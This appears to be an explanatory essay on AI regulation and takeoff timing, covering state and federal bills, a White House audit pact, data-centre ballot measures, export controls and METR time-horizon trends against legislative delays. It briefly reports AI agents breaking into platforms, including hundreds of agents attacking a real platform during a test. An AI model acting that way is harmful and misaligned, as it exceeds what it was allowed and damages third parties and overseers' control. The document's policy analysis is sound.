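California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for testing models and handling catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every thirteen minutes between July and September 2026, so bad publicity is probably the bigger deterrent.

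Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. But the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's legislators acted on warnings, well before the break-ins of summer 2026. In February 2024 they introduced a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a less strict disclosure bill, SB 53, a year later. Meadows and colleagues had thought that institutions almost never change in anticipation of a need, but California's legislature did. However, the disclosure rule took effect almost two years after the first bill was introduced, and it left out the ban on releasing dangerous models.

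The White House has moved faster by asking companies for less. By 3 August 2026, within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, it was inviting companies to review a safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). By the end of September, six companies had signed a pact on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives January dates for control standards and board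 reviews. This schedule allows about three months between signing and hiring auditors, compared with about eighteen in Illinois, but the pact isn't legally binding, so a company can drop out.

How much the public will learn from such audits is uncertain. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, it said, the evidence could speed up other developers. This may well be sincere, and the difficulty is real, because the details that would show legislators how close a takeoff is could also help a rival start one. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended on evidence withheld from them.

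None of these rules limits how much a company trains or what it releases, so we shouldn't expect them to visibly affect the growth of compute, and so far they haven't.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. It is clear what prompted the suit, which is seldom true of a law, and four months is quick for a state government. If California wins, carelessness will cost developers more, and some may test for longer before a release. But a case of this size can take years.

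### Three bills that could change the pace

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would directly affect a takeoff forecast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

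- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, prescribes the least. It sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves the testing to independent organisations.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's present practice into law.
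- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Of the three, only the SAFE AI draft deals with the feedback loop at the centre of takeoff forecasts. It would let a federal testing centre require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. In the AI Futures Model, such a rule would act directly on the research speed-up, as the forecasters' policy runs do.

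The summer's incidents may have prompted the two newest bills, which legislators wrote afterwards, but the timing doesn't prove it. A bill by itself also doesn't slow anybody down. In mid-September the Senate had a bill for an AI "kill switch", a proposed ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none had reached the floor.

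Hashim and colleagues are more hopeful about the autumn. They point out that within a few months politicians went from saying something should be done to writing three detailed bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. This looks like progress, though only towards a law that could slow development.

### Data-centre votes and export controls

Voters have had a more direct say over the physical inputs. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and went against the data centres in 40. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), five of the measures ban data centres outright, twelve ban them in part, and three, all in Maine, stop development for six months. Nine were non-binding statements of opinion. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement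 for certain large developments.

These voters were mostly not worried about superintelligence. They cited water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Marstrand and Sinclair expected people to respond to local smoke in the same way. The voters could hear the generators, so they didn't need a forecast to know about the problem. Their response could still affect AI forecasts, because a town that rejects a data centre over noise also blocks the chips it would have housed.

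Nobody has yet shown that it has done so, and Epoch AI's chip figures stop in mid-2026, too early to show any effect of the November votes. CNBC expected the results to further complicate the industry's expansion plans, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), but companies may only have to build elsewhere. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and a company they turn away can try a fifth town or another state. Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. Trapnell cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centres operating.

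Export controls target compute more directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly out of concern about China's military. There is some evidence that the controls have an effect. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money. Smuggling makes the size of the effect hard to measure. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

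Even a perfectly enforced export control would change China's share of the world's compute more than it would change the world's total. As long as chipmakers can sell everything they make, the chips that Chinese companies can't buy go to other buyers. If those buyers are the leading AI companies, a forecast of when the first company anywhere will automate AI research might even move slightly earlier.

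China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models and agents, in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and doesn't cover access through websites and apps, so it seems unlikely to slow anyone much.

### What grows in eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues see delay as the biggest problem with the SAFE AI draft. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The 1972 argument about growth during a delay applies here too.

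METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would double five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold rise. The computing power of AI chips sold, which doubles every nine months, would rise fourfold over the same period.

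| Delay | Example | Time horizon | Chip computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | From the White House pact to the deadline for auditors | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | A data-centre moratorium in Maine | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI draft, counted from its passage | 32 times | 4 times |
| 30 months | The same, if Congress takes a year to pass it | 320 times | 10 times |

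The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

This all assumes that the trends hold. The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the 18-month rise between about 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, a bias he couldn't test.

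Increasing task length by the same multiple also need not add the same amount of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. Present models are already well beyond that range, so the finding makes AI's early progress look less impressive but has less bearing on the 32-fold projection.

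A time horizon doesn't measure danger, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it describes the difficulty of self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, not how long an AI system can act on its own. The Hugging Face agents were dangerous partly because hundreds of them worked together, which a time horizon doesn't capture. The 32-fold rise describes how different the models could be from the ones legislators had in mind when they wrote the law, not a 32-fold increase in risk.

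After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward. Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect this in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If Congress had passed the SAFE AI draft the week it appeared, most of its measures would have begun around June 2028. If these forecasts are right, only the emergency orders would take effect early enough to cause the slowdown that the forecasters assume will not happen.

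### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Many people think this sum uses the wrong growth rate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but it takes longer for companies to build products on it and for people to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings, which took decades. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, regulators and employers slow adoption further.

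If, for example, the use of AI for important hospital decisions grows by 20 percent a year, a law that takes 18 months is quick enough, because use grows by a factor of only 1.3 in that time. People may therefore agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether governments have time, because they disagree about whether harm depends on what AI can do or on how widely people use it.

Some recent evidence favours the slow view. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with OpenAI and Google data on the work AI does inside those companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizons also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Epoch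 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. However, the newest models come much closer to the standard on these tasks than those of a year ago.

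Researchers who study societal adaptation want governments to use whatever time they have to prepare for harmful AI capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once a given number of people have it. For a model that helps hackers, this could mean making attacks harder to attempt, strengthening the defences of likely targets, and helping victims recover. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first system with some dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can get one. Defenders can use this period to prepare because they know what is coming.

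As the price of a given AI ability falls, society has less time to adapt before that ability becomes widely available. This problem is manageable if defenders get the new models first.

This view applies less well to harm inside an AI company. The July agents attacked a real platform during a test, which did not require any hospital or bank to adopt them first. A takeoff would also begin among the fastest adopters in the world, the AI companies' own researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system would have to prove itself in lesser tasks before anyone trusted it with real power, which would give people many chances to catch a fault. That is a reasonable description of a hospital, but it is less convincing for a company in a race, where the developers decide for themselves how much testing is enough. Slow adoption probably leaves time to deal with lost jobs and most kinds of misuse,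 but it protects much less against an accident during development.

### Late, weak, or undone by rivalry

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that "we are running out of time". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) He also writes that governments could stop the companies, the companies could stop themselves, or the estimates could be wrong. He worries that action may come too late, and the table gives that worry some support.

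Others expect action to be weak. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and that a weak law could forestall a strong one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic had promised to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws. Two months later there were stronger bills in Congress, so the leaked draft hadn't prevented them.

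Rivalry between states is the most serious of these worries, because it could make even a strong law passed in time ineffective. An American limit on the growth of AI capabilities would bind American companies, but a Chinese company could use the delay to catch up. The two governments are in much the same position as two companies that would both rather slow down but don't trust each other to do so.

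The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but this appeared in no written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

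An incident channel could help each country learn of a danger sooner, but nothing announced so far commits either to a slower pace. Even without a commitment, the United States could slow down until a rival was about to catch up. Chip controls probably lengthen the American lead, which makes a short American pause less risky. They also give the Chinese government a reason to suspect that any pause it joined would leave it permanently behind.
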